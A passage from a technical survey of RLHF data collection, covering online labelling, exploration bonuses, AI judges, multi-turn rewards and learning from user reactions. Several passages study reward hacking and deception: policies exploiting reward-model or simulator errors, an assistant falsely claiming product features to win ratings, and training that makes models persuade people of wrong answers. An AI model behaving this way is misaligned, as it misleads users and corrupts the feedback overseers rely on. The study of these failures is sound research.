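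The policies from the weekly rounds beat those trained on the initial data, but they were also trained on about 20% more comparisons and with better settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings, one on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial models' responses and the other on the same number drawn equally from the three sources. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data cannot explain this preference, but the test does not separate the benefit of the weekly rounds from that of best-of-n sampling.

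The same project shows that new comparisons help only if they measure the quality the policy has to learn next. To study harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues had some workers provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful of its two responses. These conversations drifted towards bad answers, so the data gave little information about what an excellent answer to a harmful request would look like. Some early policies learned to score well simply by recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues planned to have workers choose the best response in future, which would give the reward model examples of good refusals.

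### Four ways to spend the same labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured how many labels online collection saves with a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an openly available language model. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, in batches of 64, with one labelled pair per prompt. They set aside another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

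A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback labelled these pairs instead of people. It scored the two responses, used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into the probability that one would be preferred over the other, and chose between them at random according to that probability.

The researchers compared four regimes.

| Regime | Responses that the simulated labeller compares | When the reward model and policy change |
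|---|---|---|
| Offline | From the starting model | Once all the labels are in |
| Periodic | From the latest round's policy | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels), starting afresh with all labels so far |
| Online | Two chosen at random from 16 by the current policy | A little after every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | The two from 16 whose comparison is most informative | A little after every batch |

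Shorter periods improve the periodic regime, but each period requires another full round of training. Even with 400 batches per period, collecting 200,000 labels takes about eight rounds. The online regimes avoid full retraining by updating the existing models.

Asghari and colleagues also use each label for more than one policy update. After the reward model has learned from a new batch, the policy trains on the pairs that the simulated labeller judged, and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses to each prompt. It then trains on its own responses to 64 further prompts, which the reward model scores without new labels. They also tried updating the policy online without a separate reward model. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the method above, which fits the earlier evidence that a separate reward model makes better use of comparisons.

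### Choosing the most informative pair

Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, many of which are hardly worth labelling. To choose which to label, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks, or heads, to the reward model. The heads share the same large language model and learn from the same labels, but each contains a fixed random part, which helps keep their predictions different where there is little data. Together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

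Each head estimates the probability that the labeller will prefer the first response in a pair. The algorithm sends the labeller the pair for which these 100 estimates have the highest variance.

Suppose every head gives the first response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The label is unpredictable, but the variance is zero because all the heads rate the responses as about equally good, so the label would provide little information. For another pair, half the heads predict 10% and half predict 90%. The average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and either label would be evidence against half the heads' predictions.

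In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks whether a passage about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Pessimistic methods use ensembles of reward models to avoid responses on which the models disagree. This makes sense if no one will ever check those responses, but if people can label them, they are the most useful ones to label.

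In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose clips by how much three reward models disagreed about them. In some tasks, this did worse than choosing at random. They called the method a crude approximation to the value of the information.

### Keeping online training from collapsing

Policies trained with earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a number of batches and then deteriorate sharply. Developers can lower the learning rate to delay the decline or return to a policy saved before it, but in Asghari and colleagues' tests, both remedies produced a worse policy than their own method did.

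Their remedy is a small change to the policy update. For each response in a pair, the update changes its log probability in proportion to

p − ½ + ε,

where p is the reward model's probability that this response beats the other, and ε is a small positive number. If p is 0.6 for one response, it is 0.4 for the other. Without ε, the update would push the first up with strength 0.1 and the second down with the same strength. If ε were 0.02, the strengths would be 0.12 up and 0.08 down. The update still favours the better response, but it now raises more than it lowers.

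A plausible reason this helps is that lowering one response's probability has to raise the probability of others, possibly including ones the policy has never sampled. DPO has the same weakness. The extra term keeps somewhat more of the probability on responses the policy does produce.

The algorithm also penalises KL divergence from a running average of the policy's recent versions, instead of the usual divergence from the original reference model. This prevents sudden changes but lets the policy move a long way over the course of training. With a fixed reward model, that would risk over-optimisation, but here new labels keep arriving for the policy's latest outputs.

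### A measured tenfold gain and an extrapolated thousandfold gain

The researchers compared each trained policy with the starting model on the 1,000 evaluation prompts. Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels did as well as offline RLHF with 200,000, a measured gain in label efficiency of more than ten times. Earlier work on choosing informative comparisons had reported gains of two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts. Periodic and ordinary online training also beat offline training, so part of the gain comes from using the current policy's responses and part from choosing among them.

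The paper's thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates w after n labels, with separate values of a and b for each regime. Each doubling of the labels then shrinks the remaining share of losses by the same factor, 2^(−b). When they extended the curves, 1 million labels with exploration matched 1 billion offline labels, which is 5,000 times as many as they used.

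The result is very sensitive to the slopes. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, the slope b must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If b were only 1.8 times as large, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230. The formula also assumes that offline training would approach a 100% win rate given enough labels, which poor coverage might prevent.

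The tenfold gain was measured on simulated preferences, and the same reward model both supplied the labels and scored the results. A policy that learned to exploit that model's errors would therefore have appeared to improve. All four regimes shared this flaw, but the one that learns the simulator's preferences fastest may also benefit most from its errors. The simulated choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, whereas human labellers disagree with one another and shift their standards. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy to make its preferences complex, like people's, but the tenfold gain has not been tested with human labels.

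### Why the current model may never try the best response

Sampling from the current policy is a good way to find overrated responses, because training makes them common, but it often misses underrated ones. If the policy gives an excellent response a probability of 0.0001, labellers who compare 1,000 pairs have only an 18% chance of seeing it. Training also raises the probability of the responses they see and like, which can make the excellent one even rarer.

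*Exploratory Preference Optimization* calls this passive exploration, since the policy's randomness alone decides what people judge. The paper proves that it can fail even with only two possible responses. If the reference model rarely gives the better one, an online form of DPO that labels one pair per round can, with constant probability, remain well short of the best policy for

½ × exp( 1/(8β) )

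rounds. For β = 0.02 this is about 260 rounds, and for β = 0.01 about 134,000. A small β permits the policy to move far from the reference model, but the policy has no reason to move towards a response that nobody has judged.

An exploration bonus gives it one. In the paper's algorithm, XPO, labellers compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. The policy then minimises

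(DPO loss on all the pairs so far) + α × Σ log π(ỹ | x),

where the sum runs over the reference model's responses ỹ in those pairs and α sets the strength of the bonus. The second term lowers the probability of these familiar responses, so other responses become more likely.

The derivation of DPO shows why this counts as optimism. For the optimal policy, the reward of a response equals β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, where the last term measures how much reward is available for the prompt. If the probability of a familiar response falls while its reward stays the same, β log Z must be larger. The policy is then optimal under the assumption that better responses exist than those already seen. If that assumption is wrong, new labels correct the policy.

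With this bonus, the number of labels needed depends on how well the best possible data collection method could cover good responses, rather than on how well the reference model covers them. The best method's coverage may be far better than the reference model's.

The practical evidence for XPO is slight. In a trial that trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another model as the judge, XPO scored 29.4% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of chat responses. The same procedure without the bonus scored 27.3% and 24.9. Runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points, according to the paper.

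### What to compare a new response with

Comparing a new response with a much worse one can produce a label that provides little information. Suppose the reference model's response has a reward of 0, the current policy's has 6, and a rare better one has 8. Labellers would prefer the current policy's response to the reference response 99.75% of the time, and the better response to the reference response 99.97% of the time. They would have to make thousands of comparisons to detect that difference. If they compared the two good responses directly, they would prefer the better one 88% of the time.

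*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a general weakness of earlier methods. The number of labels in these methods' guarantees grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because under the Bradley–Terry model the win probability hardly changes once the gap in reward is large. The range is large whenever one answer is clearly right and another clearly wrong.

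Chen and colleagues' algorithm periodically replaces the opponent with the policy it has learned so far. It bases the bonus on how often a response might beat the opponent rather than on how high its reward might be. The number of labels it needs then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards. They also report better results on public benchmarks than methods that use earlier bonuses and methods that use none.

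Drawing both responses from the current policy doesn't solve the problem either. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses, where the first has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. An earlier algorithm, VPO, measures its uncertainty about each response relative to a fixed baseline, which in this example is the first response. If labellers haven't seen the first response, the other two look uncertain, so VPO's exploration bonus favours them. Labellers then compare the two poor responses with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the first. Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, VPO can stay at least 0.5 short of the best policy for exponentially many rounds.

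They propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and measuring uncertainty relative to the current policy. The response used for comparison then improves as training goes on. Summed over T rounds, the shortfall from the best policy grows in proportion to T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or roughly √T when β is small, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof covers only a single prompt with a limited list of possible responses. Still, Li and Yan take a different route from Chen and colleagues and reach much the same advice, that a new response is usually best compared with a recent one.

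### When rounds are enough without a bonus

Kim and colleagues argue that ordinary on-policy rounds already improve coverage from one round to the next. Training on the first batch of labels moves the policy somewhat closer to the best one. The updated policy's responses then cover the best policy's responses better, so the next batch is more informative, and so on.

They prove this for a simplified class of policies. To bring the error in the policy's parameters down to ε, an offline method needs on the order of C/ε² labels in the worst case, where C is the coverage constant. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of

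R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε),

where R limits how far the best policy's parameters can be from the starting policy's. Poor coverage no longer multiplies the cost of precision. If R = 7 and C = e⁷, or about 1,100, an error of 0.01 takes about 11 million offline labels and about 490,000 on-policy ones, ignoring constants and minor factors.

This is consistent with the case for exploration, because Kim and colleagues' result requires each batch to contain at least about C comparisons, enough for the better responses to turn up in the first round. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* covers what happens with smaller batches. A developer can wait for good responses to appear if their probability is one in a thousand, but will find them only by deliberate search if it is one in a billion.

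Kim and colleagues also propose a hybrid method. The current policy generates half of the compared responses, and the other half come from a fixed distribution designed in advance to cover every relevant feature. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels does not depend on C. Computing that distribution requires solving a separate problem for every prompt, which would be hard to do for a real language model.

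### Delay, quality control and loss of diversity

If labels are collected during training, training has to pause while people compare each new batch of pairs. With 40 labellers taking three minutes a pair, as before, a batch of 64 pairs takes six minutes. Collecting 20,000 labels would therefore pause training 313 times, for about 31 hours in total. The same team would need 250 hours to collect 200,000 labels offline, but training could then run without pauses. If Asghari and colleagues' tenfold gain held for human labels, online collection would finish much sooner despite the pauses.

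Quality control may be the harder problem. Ziegler and colleagues always kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with their labellers, and by the time they identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Labellers also rewarded copying, which the researchers had not intended. The summarising policies learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but the researchers suspected that some labellers were just checking for copied text because it was quick. They partly blamed the online set-up for their failure to catch this in time.

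The software was also difficult to build and debug. Sampling, labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning all ran together, so a fault in any of them stopped the whole system.

RLHF also makes a policy's responses more alike, so labellers see a narrower range. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by giving labellers several policies at once, from different rounds and points in training. Adding an exploration bonus or selecting informative pairs serves the same purpose.

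The KL penalty can make the narrowing worse if each round measures divergence from the previous policy. Each round then multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) again, and after K rounds the policy is proportional to

π_ref × exp( K r/β ).

This is the best policy for a penalty K times weaker, so five rounds at β = 0.1 have the effect of one at β = 0.02. Kim and colleagues saw signs of this effect in REBEL, which works this way with a fixed reward model. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. They recommend measuring divergence from the original model in every round, or subtracting the reward already accounted for in earlier rounds. The moving average in Asghari and colleagues' algorithm allows similar drift, and the effect over many more batches than they ran is unknown.

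### AI judges

A language model can compare responses in seconds, which removes most of the delay in collecting new comparisons. In 2024, Shangmin Guo and others used one to label pairs of responses that the current policy had just generated, then trained the policy on those labels with DPO.

Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with open models, using trained reward models as the judges. On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy kept improving when it received newly labelled pairs in each of five rounds, but one that made five passes over the first round's pairs soon stopped improving and then got worse. They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO. With new pairs in each round, it scored 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds. Collecting new pairs therefore beat repeated passes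 over stored data only from the second round, when the judge had labelled responses from the updated policy.

Kim and colleagues' theory assumes that the judge shares people's true preferences. They note that if it doesn't, the policy will converge on the judge's preferences. They also cite warnings that training repeatedly on the same AI judge can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour.

People and AI judges can also compare responses together. Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI system could explain why it rated one response higher, and a person could check the explanation. This might help when responses become too complex for people to compare unaided. But the explanation could mislead the person, since Wen and colleagues found that training can make a model better at persuading people of wrong answers.

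### Working in rounds

After having trouble with continuous labelling, Ziegler and colleagues recommended in 2019 that developers compromise by collecting comparisons in batches. Developers would train a reward model on one batch, freeze it while the policy trains, and then collect the next batch of comparisons on the new policy's outputs. This gives people time to check the labels between rounds and lets engineers test each part of the system separately.

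Later projects followed much the same pattern. Bai and colleagues mixed stored and new human comparisons in weekly rounds. In 2024, Hanze Dong and others released an open recipe that replaced the human labellers with a trained preference model. It ran for three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each. The policy generated eight responses to every prompt, and the best and worst were kept as a training pair. Choosing the best and worst of eight is a simple form of exploration, because it brings in responses that a single pair of samples would usually miss.

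In Kim and colleagues' analysis, the first and last batches of comparisons have to be large, but those in between can be smaller. The first has to be large because the starting policy covers good responses poorly, and the last because small differences between good responses take many labels to measure. A developer with a limited labelling budget would then collect most of its labels on responses from the starting model and the nearly finished one.

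## Rewarding long-term results instead of single responses

New comparisons correct the reward model on the current policy's responses, but labellers usually still judge a response before anyone has used it. The one-step set-up of Ouyang and colleagues also leaves out what happens after a response, because each episode ends with the reward for that single response.

The reward's time horizon is separate from when people supply the labels. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, trained a preference model on stored comparisons of whole conversations, which combines offline labels with a long horizon. The table gives an example of each combination.

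| | Reward for a single response | Reward for what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Offline labels | InstructGPT | The teaching dialogues of Shani and colleagues |
| Fresh labels | The weekly rounds of Bai and colleagues, whose workers chose between two responses at each turn | The 2017 agents of Christiano and colleagues, which maximised predicted reward over many steps |

### Three horizons

A "long-term" reward can be based on at least three things. It may cover the rest of the conversation, since a clarifying question can lead to a better answer later. It may depend on what happens when the user acts on the advice, such as whether a repaired program runs. Or it may reflect the user's judgement weeks later, perhaps after the repair has caused a different fault.

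A user can be satisfied at the end of a conversation even if the help didn't work. For example, they may thank the assistant while their program still crashes. Evidence of long-term results is also harder to get, because a transcript shows the rest of the conversation but seldom what the user did afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues at first had labellers judge whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response.

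### Answering or asking

In the earlier example, a user says only that a program keeps crashing. Suppose labellers give a confident guess at the cause a score of 0.6 and a request for the error message a score of 0.4. Suppose also that the guess fixes the program 50% of the time, while the request leads to a fix 90% of the time.

| Objective | Answer at once | Ask first | Choice rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
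| Rating of the first response | 0.6 | 0.4 | Answer |
| Chance of a fix | 0.5 | 0.9 | Ask |
| Chance of a fix, minus 0.1 for the extra turn | 0.5 | 0.8 | Ask |
| Chance of a fix, minus 0.5 for the extra turn | 0.5 | 0.4 | Answer |
| Sum of ratings, if the later answer earns 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Ask |

The last objective rewards the better choice for a bad reason. Each further question would add another 0.4, even if it were useless.

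If the reference model answers and asks equally often, it fixes the program 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, the policy that is best for the ratings answers at once 88% of the time and fixes only 55% of programs. Training on the ratings therefore makes the model less useful, even though the reward model predicts them perfectly, and new ratings of the same kind would not help. If the reward is instead the chance of a fix, the best policy asks 98% of the time and fixes 89% of programs.

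### The many-turn objective and the value function

Let s_h be the conversation up to the user's h-th message and y_h the policy's response to it. The user then replies, which the policy can influence but not control. After H turns the whole conversation, s_{H+1}, receives a reward R. The objective is to maximise

E[ R(s_{H+1}) − β Σ_{h=1}^{H} log( π(y_h | s_h) / π_ref(y_h | s_h) ) ].

With H = 1, this is the usual RLHF objective. The user's replies add no terms to the KL penalty because the probability of each reply is the same under both models and cancels in the ratio.

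The reward arrives only at the end, so training needs a way to credit earlier turns. A value function V(s) estimates the final reward if the current policy continues from s, and Q(s, y) estimates it if the policy first gives response y. In the example, Q is 0.9 for asking and 0.5 for answering. If the policy asks half the time, V is 0.7, so the advantage, Q − V, is +0.2 for asking and −0.2 for answering. InstructGPT also had a value model, but its estimates covered only the current response.

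These values depend on the policy that continues the conversation. Suppose an older model used error messages so poorly that its questions led to a fix only 40% of the time. Asking would then look worse than answering in its stored conversations, even if the current policy could succeed 90% of the time after asking. Labels based on later turns can therefore go out of date as the policy changes, unlike a judgement of one response on its own.

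### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

A modest extension is to look ahead by a single exchange. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) used search questions that people had interpreted in different ways, with each accepted answer representing a simulated user. For a question about "football", one user might mean the American game and another soccer. A direct answer satisfies only one of them, but a good clarifying question can satisfy both.

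The simulated users replied to each clarifying question, and the model then answered. The researchers ranked the model's first responses by the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected. Direct answers won ties, which discouraged needless questions. Across three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training on these rankings improved F1, a measure of how well answers matched the expected ones, by 4–5% over training on ordinary preference labels. The models were also about 3% more accurate at judging when to ask a question.

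The policy still trains on preferences between first responses, and only the labels take later turns into account. Zhang and colleagues gave the simulated user the target answer, so it always had a definite goal. Real users may know less; someone with a crashing program, for example, may not know where to find the error message.

### Comparing whole conversations

Shani and colleagues argue that a labeller can hardly tell whether asking the user a question is better than answering without seeing the user's reply and how the model uses it. In their method, the policy generates two conversations from the same starting point, a preference model compares the finished transcripts, and a value function assigns credit to each turn.

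They tried two forms of this. Multi-turn RLHF fits a Bradley–Terry reward to comparisons of conversations. Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO) instead rewards a conversation for its probability of being preferred to others generated by the current policy. MTPO doesn't require preferences to fit on a single scale, and in theory it converges to a Nash equilibrium.

In the main test, a teacher model taught a topic to a simulated student without knowing how the student preferred to learn. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first method won. Gemini Ultra, the Google model that had also supplied the preference labels, judged the comparisons.

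| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Many-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| Best form of MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| Best form of MTPO against many-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The first row best tests the effect of the horizon because both methods are forms of RLHF. In that row, the smaller model gained little. For single-turn RLHF, the labelling model had to guess how each response would affect the conversation. For another baseline, Shani and colleagues played out both conversations before labelling the two responses. Many-turn RLHF still won 59% of comparisons against this baseline, with a different judge. The researchers suggest that such labels become biased as the policy changes, which is the problem described above for stored values.

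A second test used a simulated car dealer whose reward was the sale price. MTPO trained on comparisons averaged 58.6, and reinforcement learning on the price itself averaged 58.4, so using comparisons instead of numbers lost little. The example also shows that training over a longer horizon optimizes whatever result the developer measures, even one the customer doesn't want, such as a high price.

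### Comparing two futures from the same point

Two whole conversations may differ at every turn, so a preference between them does not show which turn mattered. REFUEL, a method from *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), reduces this problem. The current policy converses with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, generates two responses at that turn, and continues both conversations to the end. The difference between the two final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the responses' Q values.

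As in the derivation of DPO, the normalising term cancels between two responses to the same history. The new policy π therefore only has to minimise

[ (1/η) ( log( π(y | s) / π_t(y | s) ) − log( π(y′ | s) / π_t(y′ | s) ) ) − (R − R′) ]²,

where π_t is the current policy and η sets how far it moves.

If a fix earns 1 and a failure earns 0, one pair of conversations is weak evidence of whether asking is better than guessing. In 45% of pairs only the question leads to a fix, in 5% only the guess does, and the rest are ties. The average difference in reward is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4, which equals the gap between the success rates of 0.9 for asking and 0.5 for guessing. A squared loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average, so the model can learn this gap from individual pairs without a separate value model.

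The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model simulating the user. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses with the starting model's. REFUEL uses the same loss as REBEL, a single-turn method, so these four runs separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of the conversation history.

| Earlier turns in training | Reward covers | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
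|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Last response | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Stored | Rest of the conversation | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Written by the current policy | Last response | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Written by the current policy | Rest of the conversation (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Each change added two to three points to the average. With 500 test prompts, each single-turn figure has a standard error of about two points, so the pattern is more reliable than any one difference. REFUEL's first responses won less often than those of the top-row policy, which suggests that REFUEL gave up some immediate approval for better later turns.

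The paper's headline result is that the small model outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on long dialogues. It led by about three to four points at the fourth and fifth turns, but the larger model had the higher average, at 61.2%.

Gao and colleagues also tested the methods with users' questions fixed in advance. On one dataset, REFUEL won 79.6% of the time, while a method that trained for the rest of the conversation from stored histories won 34.4%. On Anthropic's dialogues, the win rates were much closer, at 82.8% and 78.6%. Training for later turns can therefore be harmful if the policy learns from histories it would not produce itself.

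Part of the reason is that a fixed set of conversations covers long exchanges much less well than single responses. REFUEL's guarantee depends on one coverage constant for responses and another for the histories that precede them, and the second can grow with every turn. If a good policy makes each of its responses twice as likely as it is in the data, the history before the fifth response is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely, and the history and response together are 32 times as likely.

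Other methods adapt DPO to several turns. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes one for agent tasks and another that repeats the training over several rounds.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a response by simulating what might follow it. A language model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average, over these simulated futures, of

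task success − length penalty + interactivity,

where a second language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The length penalty makes unnecessary turns costly.

One of their examples closely resembles the crashing program. A user asked for a function to split a text file into words, without saying how to treat punctuation or common words. One response was code based on a guess, and another was a question about what the user wanted. A model that scored immediate helpfulness rated the guess higher. Both responses scored zero on immediate task success, since the guess was wrong and the question contained no code. When the scoring included two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher.

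The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on writing, coding and mathematics, both on stored simulated conversations and on new ones generated during training.

| Model | Similarity to the target document | Coding problems solved | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| The same model, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| DPO on stored conversations | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
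| DPO on new conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Training on stored conversations alone produced most of the gain. Rewards based on long-term results also outperformed immediate rewards in a separate test on the writing task, so the benefit did not come just from further training.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original Llama model. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given.

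It also asked for clarification too often on a new set of questions. It asked on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10%. At these rates, it makes the right choice more often than the original model only if at least a third of the questions are ambiguous.

### When labellers look ahead by themselves

People who compare unfinished conversations often judge them partly by how they expect them to end. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, build this into the model of choice. They score an unfinished sequence of states s and actions a by its bootstrapped return,

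r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

where r expresses the person's goals and V the further reward they expect from the point where the sequence stops. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability of each choice.

Suppose a labeller cares only about getting a working program but wrongly believes that the guess succeeds 80% of the time and the question 60%. The labeller will tend to choose the guess. An ordinary reward model then learns that guessing is good in itself. A bootstrapped model can attribute the choice to V, the labeller's expectations, and keep r for programs that work. A policy that knows what really happens after each response could then serve the labeller's goal by asking. (In chess, likewise, a person may prefer positions in which they have captured the queen, but only because they expect to win from them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025)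 uses the same model of choice.)

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation is possible under two axioms. A reward function must be able to express the person's preferences over complete futures, and the person must prefer one unfinished sequence to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Any r and V that fit all the person's choices then contain the right goals, even if the person imagines the wrong future. The proof assumes a finite list of states and preferences between all unfinished sequences. Labellers who see only first responses never compare a working program with a broken one, so their choices aren't enough to separate the two parts.

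### Showing evaluators the consequences

Relying on an evaluator's expectations causes more trouble when the model can raise them. If an assistant falsely says a television has 8K resolution, an evaluator who believes the claim rewards it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore shows evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for feedback.

In their shopping task, the assistant could see the features of three products, but the user could not. The simulated user questioned the assistant and then bought one product or none. With ordinary feedback, the evaluator judged the interaction at that point, whereas with hindsight feedback it first learned how the choice turned out, for example whether the product met the user's requirement. Llama 3.1 70B simulated both the user and the evaluator and provided 10,000 training comparisons per task. The researchers trained smaller Llama models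 with both PPO and DPO. They also tested restaurant recommendations and course advice.

The user's real benefit counted as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Satisfaction rose during training with either kind of feedback, but real benefit fell below zero with immediate feedback and rose with hindsight feedback.

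Liang and colleagues then tested two DPO-trained models on 200 people, who rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

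An evaluation based on the first rating alone would have found no real difference between the two models.

The simulated outcome does not have to be perfectly accurate. An evaluator's prediction depends on what the assistant has said, so the assistant can raise its reward by distorting that prediction. If the simulator does not read the conversation, its mistakes do not depend on the assistant's claims, and the assistant gains nothing by making false claims. This works well for shopping, where the outcome comes from a table of product features. There is no such table for career advice, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more adaptive simulations.

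### Asking users again later

Real users could supply the later judgement. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose BITE, a browser extension that asks for a rating after a chatbot conversation and again after a related event. It looks for such events in the user's email. For instance, a hotel booking might prompt a second rating of earlier travel advice.

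Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer applied.

Of the five qualities tested, only trust showed a statistically significant fall (p = 0.045). With just eight participants, even the fall in clarity ratings was not significant, although they fell in all 29 cases where they changed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so whether later ratings would produce a better policy is still untested. The study also did not measure objective results. A lower second rating may reflect better information, changed expectations or hindsight bias, and a matching email does not prove that the user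 followed the advice. Many decisions also take weeks to show results, much longer than the study's 44 hours.

### Credit, delay and missing results

Long-term results are very noisy because they also depend on everything else that happens before they arrive. In the crashing-program example, the gap in success rates is large, 90% against 50%, so about nine conversations of each kind would put it two standard errors from zero. If a response raised the chance of success only from 50% to 60%, it would take about 200 of each. Most responses in a long conversation probably matter less than that. A value function reduces the noise by pooling data from many conversations, but it can introduce errors.

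Delayed results are also a problem when the policy is updated often. Asghari and colleagues updated their policy after every 64 labels. A policy updated that often would have changed many times before a rating arrived two days later, let alone several weeks later. Developers can in principle choose the horizon and the timing of labels separately, but waiting longer for a result means it comes from an older policy.

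Results will also be missing for many conversations. BITE obtained a second rating for only 39% of the conversations it recorded, and conversations that lead to an email may differ from the rest. If users leave once their problem is solved but come back with complaints, the available results will make the advice look worse than it was.

Simulation avoids the delay and the gaps, but the simulated user becomes part of the reward, and a policy can exploit its quirks much as it exploits a reward model's errors. Simulated users also tend to answer questions and continue the conversation, while real users may give up. If a share q of users leave when asked for the error message, the success rate of asking falls to 0.9 × (1 − q), and answering immediately is better when q exceeds 44%.

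The two large human studies show that some gains from simulation carry over to people, but neither measures how often users would leave. Wu and colleagues required at least eight turns of conversation, and Liang and colleagues had participants choose from fixed questions and gave them prewritten responses. To measure how often users leave, developers would have to observe people who are free to stop. Training on those people's behavior would also create an incentive for the policy to influence them.

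## Continuous learning from users and the risk of manipulation

A developer could reward a policy for how its own users react over the following weeks, and keep updating it as the reactions come in. This would combine fresh labels with a long horizon, and the person who wrote the prompt would take the labeller's place. The case for it has three premises:

1. Users know what they meant by a prompt better than labellers do.
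2. Later results show whether a response served the user better than first impressions do.
3. Continuous updates keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes.

To conclude that continuous training on users' reactions serves users better than training on stored comparisons, one must also assume that a policy can improve those reactions only by serving users better.

### What users know and what they report

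Users have information that labellers lack, such as whether an explanation of inflation is meant for schoolchildren. A user's next message may reveal some of this by correcting the response or refining the request. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on such messages directly. A model can often improve its response after reading a complaint, and the method teaches it to respond that way without the complaint. This requires no reward model or preference labels. But *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may imply several changes, each suited only to certain tasks, and that some messages give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

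Users also report very little of what they know. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, hearts that users of Meta's AI assistant can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The reward model is trained to treat all other messages as failures, although a silent user may have got what they needed. Hearts are most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often come at the end of a conversation. The reward model seemed poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. A paid labeller with time to check might have done better, despite knowing less about what the user wanted.

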